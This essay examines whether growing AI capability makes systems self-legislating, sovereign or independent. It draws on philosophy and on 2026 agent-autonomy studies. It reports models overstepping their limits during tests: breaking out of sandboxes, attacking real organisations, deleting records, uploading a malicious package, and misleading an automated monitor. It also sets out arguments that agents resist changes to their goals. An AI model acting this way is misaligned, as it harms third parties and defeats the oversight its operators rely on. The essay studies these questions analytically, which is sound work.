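# Whether growing capability makes AI systems self-legislating, sovereign or independent

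## What do capability, autonomy, sovereignty and independence mean when said of AI?

People ascribe capability, autonomy, sovereignty and independence to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, often together. As the systems do more, commentators begin to describe them as self-governing, as future rulers, or as machines that will soon not need people. Philosophers have argued about autonomy and sovereignty for centuries, while engineers and lawmakers use "autonomous" in a far weaker sense, and much of the confusion comes from mixing the two senses. The underlying dispute is about whether growing skill at tasks, by itself, makes a system self-legislating, sovereign or independent.

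In late 2026 the most capable systems are AI models that work as agents. They take a goal, break it into steps, write and run programs, read the results and carry on. They often complete software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and AI systems have proved mathematical conjectures that specialists had failed to prove for decades.

Suppose a company gives a slightly more capable coding agent of this kind a week's worth of engineering work one evening. The agent has to move the billing system to a new database, keep every test passing and leave the live customer records alone. By morning it has finished without supervision, and its code is cleaner than the company's own engineers would have produced.

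*Capability* is how well a system performs tasks, whoever set them. The agent is highly capable, and its billing work would be just as good if it had chosen the job itself or if a thief had ordered it. *Permission* is what someone has authorised a system to do, which can be narrower than what the system can do. The agent may well have a password that would let it rewrite the customer records, but the company has told it not to.

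### Working without an operator

Engineers would call the overnight agent autonomous, meaning roughly that it ran with nobody at the keyboard. This is *operating autonomy*, the degree to which a system works without human involvement. European Union law sets a very low minimum for it. Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system operates with "varying levels of autonomy", which recital 12 explains as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a program that waits for a person to type in data qualifies, so long as no human controls or exactly specifies its output. Only systems that run entirely on manual control are excluded.

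The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, defines autonomy as the result of someone delegating a decision to an authorised entity, which may then act within specific boundaries. To be autonomous rather than automated, a system must compose and choose among courses of action based on its own understanding of the situation, instead of following rules that permit no deviation. The board acknowledges that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense, so it sometimes prefers the term "autonomous capabilities".

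Delegation adds permission to the definition, and permission can differ from ability. Casanovas and Noriega (2026), in *Governance of Artificial Agency and AI Value Chains*, adopt Sartor and Omicini's distinction between a system's capacity to achieve a task on its own and an organisation's decision to entrust it with that task. The coding agent might be fit to handle the billing system alone months before any manager lets it, or a reckless manager might leave it unsupervised before it is ready.

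Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook uses "autonomy" in yet another way. Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* says that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it perceives. One cautionary example is the sphex wasp, which drags a stung caterpillar to its burrow, goes in to check the burrow, and comes out to pull the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp goes back to the dragging step, and it will do so dozens of times. The wasp has no operator, but by this standard it still lacks autonomy because it cannot learn that its inborn plan is failing. The EU definition, by contrast, does not require a system to learn after deployment.

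The coding agent meets all of these definitions. It worked unattended, chose its own route within limits and learned the company's code by reading it. But none of these definitions involves the agent choosing the purpose of its work. Russell and Norvig assume a performance measure, a standard of success that a designer typically devises, and they warn that a rational agent will pursue it to the letter. A vacuum cleaner scored by the amount of dirt it cleans up can do very well by dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. The Commission does allow that objectives may be implicit, arising from training data or from a system's interaction with its surroundings, without any developer writing them down. A system can therefore pursue an aim that nobody intended, but the system did not choose that aim either.

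### Giving oneself the law

In *Fully autonomous AI*, Totschnig finds the engineers' notion of autonomy oddly weak compared with the philosophers'. The Greek parts of "autonomy" mean "self" and "law", and Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, defined it as "the property of the will by which it is a law to itself". Totschnig's example of an autonomous agent is one that decides of its own accord to pursue knowledge or justice. An agent with a predetermined and unchangeable goal is not autonomous in this sense, however cleverly it pursues that goal.

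*Self-legislation* is this stronger property of choosing the principles one acts on and being bound by them because one accepts them. A creature that followed no principles would not be self-legislating. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* explains, freedom in Kant's sense consists in being bound by laws of one's own making, not in the absence of laws. The entry compares this to a state, which governs itself when its laws express the will of its citizens. An occupied country may have excellent laws that its people follow scrupulously, but it lacks autonomy because a foreign power made those laws. The opposite of self-legislation is *heteronomy*, which means acting on a principle that comes from outside one's own reason or will.

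Someone else ordered the coding agent to leave the customer records alone, and the simplest explanation of why it complied is that training made it follow such orders. On the face of it, this is heteronomy, which means being governed by rules that come from outside oneself. It is harder to say whether training could ever give a system principles that it holds as its own, and the same question arises about human upbringing.

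Kant illustrated the contrast with a turnspit, a device that rotates meat over a fire and that, "when once it is wound up, also accomplishes its movements of itself". The turnspit has a limited operating autonomy, since nobody has to turn the handle. Chiodo (2021), in *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)*, compares this passage with the vocabulary of driverless cars and asks how the word Kant chose for what is essentially human came to be applied to vehicles. She traces part of the puzzle to the Greek. "Autonomy" joins *autos*, self, to *nomos*, law. "Automation" goes back to a verb meaning to act of oneself, offhand or at random, and Automatia was the goddess of chance. Both words describe something that comes from the self, but only "autonomy" specifies that it is a law.

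Etymology cannot settle what a machine is, and "offhand" poorly describes an agent that plans its way through a week of engineering. Kant's turnspit is a better guide. Kant distinguished automata driven by matter from automata driven by representations, and he thought humans would belong to the second kind if they had only psychological freedom. A coding agent that works from an internal picture of the software also fits the second kind. On this view, greater sophistication can move a thing from the first kind to the second, but it remains an automaton.

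Chiodo suspects that people call cars autonomous so that they can shift their own responsibility onto them. The University of Cape Town's *Self-Driving Cars & Care Bots* (2025) makes a similar complaint and recommends "independent" as the honest term for such machines. It reasons that robots lack self-legislation because programming and external inputs determine what they do. That premise deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. It fits a care robot that issues medication reminders better than it fits a trained model, whose behaviour nobody wrote rule by rule. Anyone who relies on it also needs to explain why genes and upbringing don't rule out self-legislation in people.

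### Supremacy by right and supremacy in fact

*Sovereignty* is supreme authority within a domain. The classic treatment is the chapter *Concerning Sovereignty* in *De la république* (1576), by the French theorist Jean Bodin, who defined sovereignty as "absolute and perpetual power". Under this definition, a person can have enormous power without being sovereign. A Roman dictator could command the whole state, but only for a term. A king's lieutenant might judge and govern in the king's place for life. Bodin considered neither sovereign, because whoever delegates power keeps a right to step in. He thought it absurd that delegation could transfer sovereignty, since the lieutenant could then turn it against his prince. Nor did exemption from the law make someone sovereign. The Roman people released Pompey from the laws for five years, but he remained their subject throughout.

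The coding agent is a low-ranking lieutenant in this sense. If the company gave it free use of all the company's servers, it would still be a lieutenant, but with more authority.

*Authority* is a right to direct others that gives them a reason to obey, as distinct from the power to force them to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* emphasizes the word "right". A sovereign holds what the philosopher R. P. Wolff calls "the right to command and correlatively the right to be obeyed", and derives it from a mutually acknowledged source of legitimacy, such as a constitution or hereditary law. *Dominance* is the ability to prevail over everyone else, with or without the right to do so.

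Bodin can be read both ways on whether sovereignty requires a right to rule or only the power to do so. He writes of a magistrate who keeps office by force after his term has ended, "The tyrant is a true sovereign for all that," and compares him to a robber, whose possession of the goods is real although unlawful. On that passage alone, supreme power would be enough for sovereignty. But Bodin opens the same book by denying that a band of robbers is a commonwealth, however fairly they share the spoils, because they lack rightly ordered government. Most later definitions of sovereignty have kept the element of right. Some philosophers, including Thomas Hobbes, have held that irresistible power itself gives a right to rule, but even they treat power and right as distinct, since they claim that one produces the other.

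Sovereignty also differs from self-legislation, though the two are easy to confuse because philosophers sometimes describe personal autonomy as "sovereignty over oneself" (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Autonomy, ethical*). Kant's autonomous will is bound by the law it makes, while Bodin's sovereign stands above his own statutes, though not above God's law or his contracts with other people. Bodin argues that nobody can oblige himself in a matter that depends on his own free will. An AI system that became sovereign in Bodin's sense would have subjects, while one that became autonomous in Kant's sense would be bound by its own law and might have no subjects.

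### Material independence

*Material independence* is the ability to keep running without supplies, maintenance or consent from others. The coding agent had almost none, because it ran on chips that others made and maintained, with electricity that others sold, under an account that others could close.

The word "independence" can confuse because it already has other meanings. In the AI Act's recital and in the Cape Town essay, it means working without an operator, which is operating autonomy. Ford (1998), in *Sovereignty*, lists independence from external domination among the traditional marks of a sovereign, and that concerns who may give orders. A country that imports all its oil can still be fully sovereign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a country's sovereignty towards outsiders even depends on their recognition.

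### One property at a time

The overnight agent has capability and, for one night, a good deal of operating autonomy, but it lacks self-legislation, sovereignty and material independence. Each of those can also occur more or less on its own.

A trainee at the same company might write poor code, live on her wages and take orders from everyone in the building, yet refuse to build a feature that deceives customers because she has thought about lying and holds herself to a rule against it. The agent does everything on the work list better than she does, but only she legislates for herself. Self-legislation does need some capability, because she has to be able to reason about principles, but it needs far less than doing a week's engineering in a night.

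Bodin gives an example of a sovereign who did not govern. An old law of Scotland gave the government of the whole realm to the next of kin whenever the king was a child, on condition that everything was done in the king's name. A small child could hardly run a kingdom, depended on other people's care, and was too young to have worked out any principles. He was still sovereign, and the regent who did all the governing only exercised a power that belonged to the child. A very capable AI system acting for a much less capable owner would be in the regent's position.

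Material independence requires the least intelligence. The dung beetle, another of Russell and Norvig's examples, digs and stocks its nest without human supplies or permission. Yet if someone takes the ball of dung from its grasp, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest without it.

### Two other uses of "sovereign"

In current policy debate, the "sovereign" in "sovereign AI" usually refers to a country, not a machine. In *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, Belli (2026) defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems and so keep control over them. This capacity spans several layers, including data, models, computing power and energy. The separation between power and right also appears at the level of nations. In *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of 72 references on this and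 related subjects, Tran (2026) insists that capacity and legitimacy are distinct questions. A regulator can have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to use them, while a large technology firm can have the capacity without democratic authorisation.

In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "sovereign" for one type of AI. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide, summarises his types: an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next, and a sovereign acts autonomously in the world in pursuit of objectives that may be very long-range. The guide points out that even an AI with an office job and no ambition to take over the world would count as a sovereign. The coding agent is a genie. If the company told it to look after the billing system from now on, it would become more like a sovereign, but it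 would have no more authority over anyone than before. Bostrom also holds that the types do not differ in their ultimate capabilities, because each could more or less emulate the others, so in his scheme an AI is a sovereign because of its mandate rather than its skill.

### The argument and its two readings

With the words fixed, the argument against the popular inference runs as follows.

1. Capability is how well a system performs tasks, whoever set them.
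2. Self-legislation requires that a system choose the principles it acts on and be bound by them because it accepts them.
3. Sovereignty requires a right to direct others, supreme within some domain, and not only the power to make them comply.
4. Material independence requires that a system be able to keep running without supplies, upkeep or consent from others.
5. A system can perform tasks to any standard, including better than every human, without meeting the requirements in 2, 3 or 4.
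6. Therefore capability does not by itself confer self-legislation, sovereignty or material independence.

The first four premises are definitions, so the argument depends mainly on premise 5, which is not equally secure for all three properties. It is most secure for sovereignty, because sovereignty is a right, and doing any number of tasks well does not amount to having a right. It also looks fairly secure for self-legislation, since a system might reason superbly about which principles to adopt, as an exercise somebody set, and not be bound by its answer. It is least secure for material independence, because keeping oneself running is partly a matter of skill. Operating a power station, replacing a failed chip and stopping whoever wants to cut the supply are all tasks, and a system that could do every task well would know how to do them. It would still lack the power station, the chip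 factory and the machines to work them, so even material independence requires something besides capability, though mostly equipment and access.

Much depends on whether "by itself confer" is read conceptually or causally. On the *conceptual* reading, the disputed inference is that being capable amounts to being self-legislating, sovereign or independent, or includes it, as being a triangle includes having three sides. One clear counterexample refutes that claim, and the overnight agent is one. On the *causal* reading, the inference is that capability tends to bring about the other properties, as heavy drinking tends to cause liver disease. One capable agent that lacks those properties doesn't refute this claim, just as one healthy drinker doesn't refute the link between drinking and liver disease. Someone who holds the causal view can accept every definition and example above and reply that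 the agent is an early case.

That person can point to two mechanisms. Totschnig argues that an AI which develops a general understanding of the world and of itself may well change its final goal, the thing it pursues for its own sake. He rejects the prevailing view that a rational agent would never do so because the change would work against the goal it already has. The second mechanism is more mundane and depends on people. Managers who see good work hand over longer jobs with fewer checks, and a company that has let its engineers go may depend on the agent too much to switch it off.

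A defender of the argument can reply to the second route that if people handed over control, the system got it from the handover and not from its capability. That is correct on a strict reading of "by itself". But the reply has little practical importance if handovers routinely follow capability, because someone deciding whether to build a system has as much reason to worry about a property that reliably arrives with capability as about one that is part of it. The argument is therefore strong on the conceptual reading and open on the causal one. Evidence on the causal reading has to come from how systems change as they become more capable and from what people do with them.

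## Does a more capable system act more freely?

Operating autonomy seems to follow capability more closely than the other disputed properties do. The company left its coding agent alone overnight because the agent was good enough, and a better agent would presumably get longer jobs and fewer checks. But Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that a developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy without changing its skills or surroundings. They define autonomy as how far the developer designs the agent to work without its user's involvement. On their account, a developer could keep a very capable agent under close control without making it worse at its work.

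### One agent and one request under five arrangements

In their example, an agent shares a computer with its user and can operate windows and menus, browse the web, run code and write documents. The user wants help working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The model, tools and request stay fixed, and only the user's role changes.

When the user is an *operator*, the user does the planning, even if the agent could plan the whole project. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a browser, summarises a report at the click of a button and offers completions when the user starts to write code. When the user is a *collaborator*, the agent drafts a plan, the user rewrites parts of it, and they divide the work. The user might hand over the reading and keep the data analysis, and can take over the agent's share at any time.

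When the user is a *consultant*, the agent leads and asks which parts of the literature deserve a closer look. The user can pause it and request changes but can no longer take over directly. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off, for example to log in to a database or settle the report's format. An *observer* gets an activity log and an emergency off-switch. The agent finds the data, writes the code and delivers a finished report, and the user cannot redirect it along the way.

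This thought experiment refutes the idea that a capable agent has to run unsupervised, though it doesn't show how often developers choose each arrangement. The company could make its billing agent ask before every command without reducing the agent's knowledge of databases. Feng and colleagues also describe the converse case, in which an agent that can only call a calculator may run in the background all day, working through large volumes of sums with nobody watching.

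However, developers can reduce an agent's autonomy more easily than they can increase it. Making a strong agent ask for help more often always works, but a weak agent made to ask less often on a hard task will fail unattended. Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy by running an agent alone, then adding human help in stages until it reaches a chosen success rate. The agent's level depends on the least help it needed. A better model will tend to count as more autonomous on this test even if nobody has redesigned anything, which fits poorly with the claim that capability and autonomy are separate. Feng and colleagues accept that capability influences autonomy. A narrower claim still holds, which is that capability limits how much unsupervised work is worth allowing, and people decide how much to allow.

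### Permission depends on other parties

*ARC*, a proposal for certifying and authorising robots (Eide and Holt, 2026), treats capability as a property of the system, and permission as a relation between the system, the place where it works, the people it serves and whoever oversees it. Each authorisation covers one identified robot, one class of task and one site. Permission to move stock unsupervised in a warehouse does not count towards permission to work in a care home, even if the robot's test results are identical.

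Eide and Holt give the example of a care-home resident who tells a robot, "Give me my insulin." The robot should refuse politely and call a nurse, because giving medication lies outside its authority. Steadier hands and better medical knowledge would not change that, though time on the job might change what it may do elsewhere in the building. For one intermediate level of autonomy, Eide and Holt suggest at least 400 supervised hours at the site with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or at most one in 400 hours. They have no experimental support for these numbers.

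Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, applies the idea to autonomy. On this account, an agent is delegated if someone holds a mandate over it, meaning an authorisation they can revoke, and autonomous if no one does. The billing agent is delegated, but if the company withdrew its mandate and left it running, and nobody else took the mandate on, the same agent with the same skills would become autonomous. Ferreira distinguishes holding a mandate from ownership, which is the power to keep an agent running or shut it down. A vendor might have that power while a customer holds the mandate. Autonomy in this sense falls well short of self-legislation. One of Ferreira's examples is a program that learns a game by playing against itself, and someone else may have supplied its goal.

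One commercial case comes close to a controlled comparison, because different users get the same model with different permissions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it offers one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable's filters block tasks such as penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and Anthropic sends a different model's answer instead.

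### How much latitude users gave

All of this concerns what developers and owners could do. The best evidence of what users did is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. The data came from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions, and from the service customers use to build their own agents, where they could see only individual *tool calls*, such as running a program or sending a message.

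Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across new model releases. Anthropic reasons that the figure should have jumped at each release if better models were the only cause. It suggests that users were also coming to trust the tool and trying more ambitious work, while the product around the model improved.

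Approval habits also changed with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Instead of checking each step in advance, they stepped in when something went wrong, so they were more careful than the 40% figure alone suggests.

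Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", in which models could handle more autonomy than people give them. One reason is the smooth rise, which implies that existing models had room to do more. Anthropic also found that between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. It also cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns against comparing that directly with its own 45-minute figure, since METR measures how hard a task is for a human and Anthropic measures how long the model ran.

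The overhang is plausible, but its size is unclear. A model that fails half of its five-hour tasks cannot "handle" them well enough for a manager to rely on it. The most common reason people interrupted the agent, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, so some of the supervision was useful. The study also covers only one company's models, and its session data come from one product used overwhelmingly for programming, where mistakes are unusually easy to catch.

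Greater capability could still explain the smooth rise if users take weeks to discover what a new model can do and loosen control as they learn. The smoothness only rules out an immediate effect, in which everyone loosens control as soon as a better model arrives. Users' experience and model quality are also hard to separate, because a user's 750th session comes later than the first and may run on a newer model. The staff figures, which show success rising as interventions fell, fit the view that capability leads people to loosen control.

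### When models went beyond their permission

Unlike the agents described so far, several models in 2026 went outside the limits that humans had set. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. It found this by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and a later search turned up a fourth case. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

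Anthropic's model Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, testers deliberately enabled internet access, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that two OpenAI models escaped containment and breached the developer platform Hugging Face, and that another accessed an Australian health database.

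Under Feng and colleagues' definition, none of these models became more autonomous, because nobody redesigned them. The definition is limited because a developer's design determines only how much a system is allowed to do alone. How much it actually does alone also depends on whether the barriers hold and how the model behaves when they fail.

In its September assessment of the four incidents, Anthropic found no sign that the break-ins served any goal beyond the assigned task. It attributed them to recklessness, meaning that the models kept trying to solve the exercise even when this could cause harm, and to biased reasoning, meaning that they read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. In its documentation for the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports oversteps in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, and likewise describes them as aimed at the user's task "rather than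 pursuing any independent goal".

If that is right, overstepping of this kind is not self-legislation. A salesman who forges signatures to meet his quota is breaking one of his employer's rules to satisfy another, and he is more completely governed by the quota than his honest colleagues are.

Self-legislation requires a system to choose a principle and hold itself to it. Nobody told these models to put finishing the task above staying within bounds, so they arguably chose that ranking themselves, but they did not hold to it consistently. Anthropic re-ran the incidents from selected points with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 attacked far less often when the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Mythos 5 carried on despite strong hints that its surroundings were real, but stopped when the proof was unambiguous. In one simulated test, a model argued that publishing a package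 to a registry did not really count as attacking the registry, an excuse it would not have needed if it had adopted "finish the task at any cost" as its law.

The one apparently principled act in the incidents was just as inconsistent. An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, stopped its attack as soon as it recognised that the target was real. But when Anthropic re-ran that moment, the model stopped only about 5.5% of the time, too rarely to suggest that it was following a principle against attacking strangers.

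These findings about motive deserve some caution because they rest partly on the models' written reasoning, which is an imperfect record of why a model acts. Anthropic said in July that the models had apparently taken their targets for part of a simulation, but in September it called that claim too strong. It has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR. A priority that training instilled unintentionally could still belong to the system in some sense, which is a question about where a model's values come from.

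### Does overstepping grow with capability?

Overstepping might become more common as models improve, even if it isn't self-legislation. Anthropic tested its newest models in more than 1,800 scenarios using a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to confine an agent to certain files and connections. Most of the tasks were impossible to complete without leaving the sandbox. Help Net Security gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside it. Anthropic later published a similar test, Siren, with routine maintenance tasks in 26 sandboxes. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports how often models misused outside material in Siren, counting only uses that any reasonable reading of the task would forbid.

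| Model | Used outside resources, first test | Misused outside resources, Siren |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 12.7% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | between 0.6% and 1.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | between 0.6% and 1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | between 0.6% and 1.6% |

Mythos 5.2 is the stronger model. An engineer at Mozilla, which uses Claude models to find flaws in Firefox, told Help Net Security that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results. Yet Mythos 5.2 used outside resources less than a tenth as often as Mythos 5, so a more capable model does not have to overstep more.

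The cause of the fall is harder to establish. The models differ in many ways besides capability, and according to Clubic the researchers struggle to explain the result, although they did see Mythos 5.2's use of outside resources decline during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. The four newest models also raised the possibility of a test more often, in 43% to 67% of Siren scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. Suspecting a test might make a model behave better, but it could also make it behave worse, since in Anthropic's recreations of the hacking incidents the models did serious harm only when they took some part of the situation to be fake. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) points out that the Siren rates are not estimates of everyday behaviour.

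A comparison within a single model gives better evidence that training matters. Anthropic took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and gave one copy extra exercises to teach it appropriate limits. Some of these exercises set a task that was impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the half-trained version averaged about 5.2, the finished Mythos 5 about 4.1 and the copy with the extra exercises about 2.8. The finished model and the copy shared much of their training, so a large gap in capability is unlikely to explain the difference between them. However, the scale measures excuses rather than break-ins, and the test was small.

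OpenAI's models moved in the opposite direction for a while. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Taken with the Claude results, this suggests that overstepping has no fixed relation to capability and can rise or fall from one generation to the next. A developer who assumes that it will decline without deliberate work may end up with a model like Mythos 5.

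### A model that its developer held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

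OpenAI built GPT-6.1 Astra to do harder tasks with less human help, but its skill did not entitle it to release. In Eide and Holt's terms, it had the capability, but OpenAI withheld the permission. That decision was about release to users, for which Jain said OpenAI sets a particularly high bar. A model can still do a good deal inside the company that made it, and the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere involved models that were being developed or tested.

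The reasons for the decision also make it harder to separate capability from overstepping. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had improved on what Jain called "model laziness", its tendency to give up when a task became hard. Anthropic had faced a similar trade-off with Mythos 5. It left some of the exercises that teach limits out of that model's training, partly because weak evidence suggested that they made models lazy, and employees found the result much more usable. Anthropic now calls the omission a mistake and doubts that the exercises caused much laziness.

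Persistence helps make an agent good at long jobs, but it also keeps the agent trying unauthorized options after the permitted ones have failed. Developers who train for persistence alone can therefore expect some overstepping. Mythos 5.2 is evidence that, with effort, they can make agents persistent with much less overstepping.

### When supervision can't keep up

A better argument for the causal reading than the break-ins is that people give an agent longer and more complicated work as it improves, and that work takes more effort to check. The February study found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures may be overestimates, because the classifier sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less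 practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom anyway.

The jobs have since become far larger. In TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*, an Anthropic engineer asks Fable 5.2 to design an operating system, and more than 1,000 agents write, test and review the code over eight days. Suppose each agent took 500 actions and a person spent ten seconds approving each one. The approvals alone would take about 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks, so buyers would be unlikely to use the system that way.

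A person who does sit through the approval requests may stop reading them. Feng and colleagues worry about this rubber-stamping, and that a misaligned agent could exploit a bored supervisor's inattention to gain more autonomy. They also concede that with very complex material, a user who steps in may introduce errors the agent would have avoided. Supervision then takes time and makes the work worse, so a manager has good reason to drop it.

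Supervisors can use AI to monitor AI, and they have little choice when there are too many transcripts for people to read. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for further break-ins and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. But capable models can mislead automated monitors too. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only around 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the software-repository incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

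So greater capability can cause AI systems to be given more latitude, even though each extension is a human decision. Feng and colleagues are right that a developer can always make the user an approver rather than an observer. But that choice means giving up more as agents improve, and a company whose competitors have chosen otherwise may feel that it has no choice.

People can still supervise an AI system less closely without giving it more permissions. Exame describes how Anthropic limits the files and network connections that Claude Code can reach, so the agent can work without constant approvals inside a boundary someone set in advance. Clear rules also help. When the Siren researchers described the sandbox to the models and told them to stop and report if a task needed access they lacked, the models left it 68% to 96% less often. The newest models then left in about 2% of cases or fewer,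 but Mythos 5 still left in almost a quarter.

Such boundaries also fail. On 20 September, according to Mint, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to train offline found a way around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI could have stopped the model at any time, but until it did, the model acted more freely than anyone had authorized.

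## Could greater intelligence lead a system to replace the goal it was given?

The models that broke out of their test environments in 2026 were, as far as Anthropic could tell, still trying to finish the exercises people had set them. Dropping an assigned goal for another, which Totschnig thinks a general intelligence may well do, would be far more radical. Writers who disagree with him rely on two claims that are easy to confuse: the orthogonality thesis, which concerns what combinations of intelligence and goal are possible, and the finality argument, which concerns whether an agent would change a goal it already has.

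### Any goal with any level of intelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom sets out the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. An extremely intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island, or about making as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom includes "more or less" because a very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent machine that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

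Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is close to capability. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom doesn't take a side, because the man could be a superb planner even if it is. For example, he could schedule all his dental work for Tuesdays.

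One objection to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a very intelligent agent would discover truths about what is good, and that believing them would move it to act. David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, held that beliefs never move anyone without some desire. Bostrom thinks Hume's view would support the thesis, but that the thesis does not depend on it. Even if beliefs alone can motivate, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or it might become arbitrarily intelligent without acquiring such beliefs. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a commentary on his later book, notes how much he relies on the possibility of designers making final goals both stable and overwhelming.

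The thesis only concerns what is possible, so it does little to confirm or refute the causal reading. *General purpose intelligence* defends a narrower version made up of three claims: superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, humans who could build human-level AI could give it an extremely broad range of goals, and they could do the same with any superintelligence they went on to build. All three claims could be true even if nearly every system that companies build drifts towards similar goals as it improves.

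### Scoring a change of goal

Totschnig calls the reasoning that is supposed to rule out such drift the *finality argument*. He finds it in the work of Bostrom and two other writers on advanced AI, Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. It runs as follows.

1. A rational agent chooses the action that it expects to do best by its current final goal.
2. Changing its final goal is an action, so the agent judges it in the same way.
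3. After the change the agent would work for something else, and would achieve less of what it currently aims at.
4. Therefore a rational agent will not change its final goal.

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), Omohundro concludes that almost all advanced systems will protect their utility functions, which score how much an agent values each outcome. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on his website, gives the example of a chess robot that resists an attempt to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. Bostrom considers keeping a final goal to be, in a sense, more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself needn't care about any particular copy, but it has reason to care that the copies pursue the same goal.

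To illustrate the scoring, suppose an agent built to make paperclips evaluates whether to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems instead, and forecasts the results of each choice. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Choice | Paperclips made | Hectares of wetland preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Adopt the preservation goal | 10,000 | 5,000 |

When the agent decides, it still has the paperclip goal, so it compares its options using only the paperclip column, where keeping that goal wins by a hundred to one. If it already had the preservation goal, it would use only the wetland column, where preservation wins by fifty to one. A more intelligent agent would forecast both columns more accurately, but its current goal would still determine which column it used.

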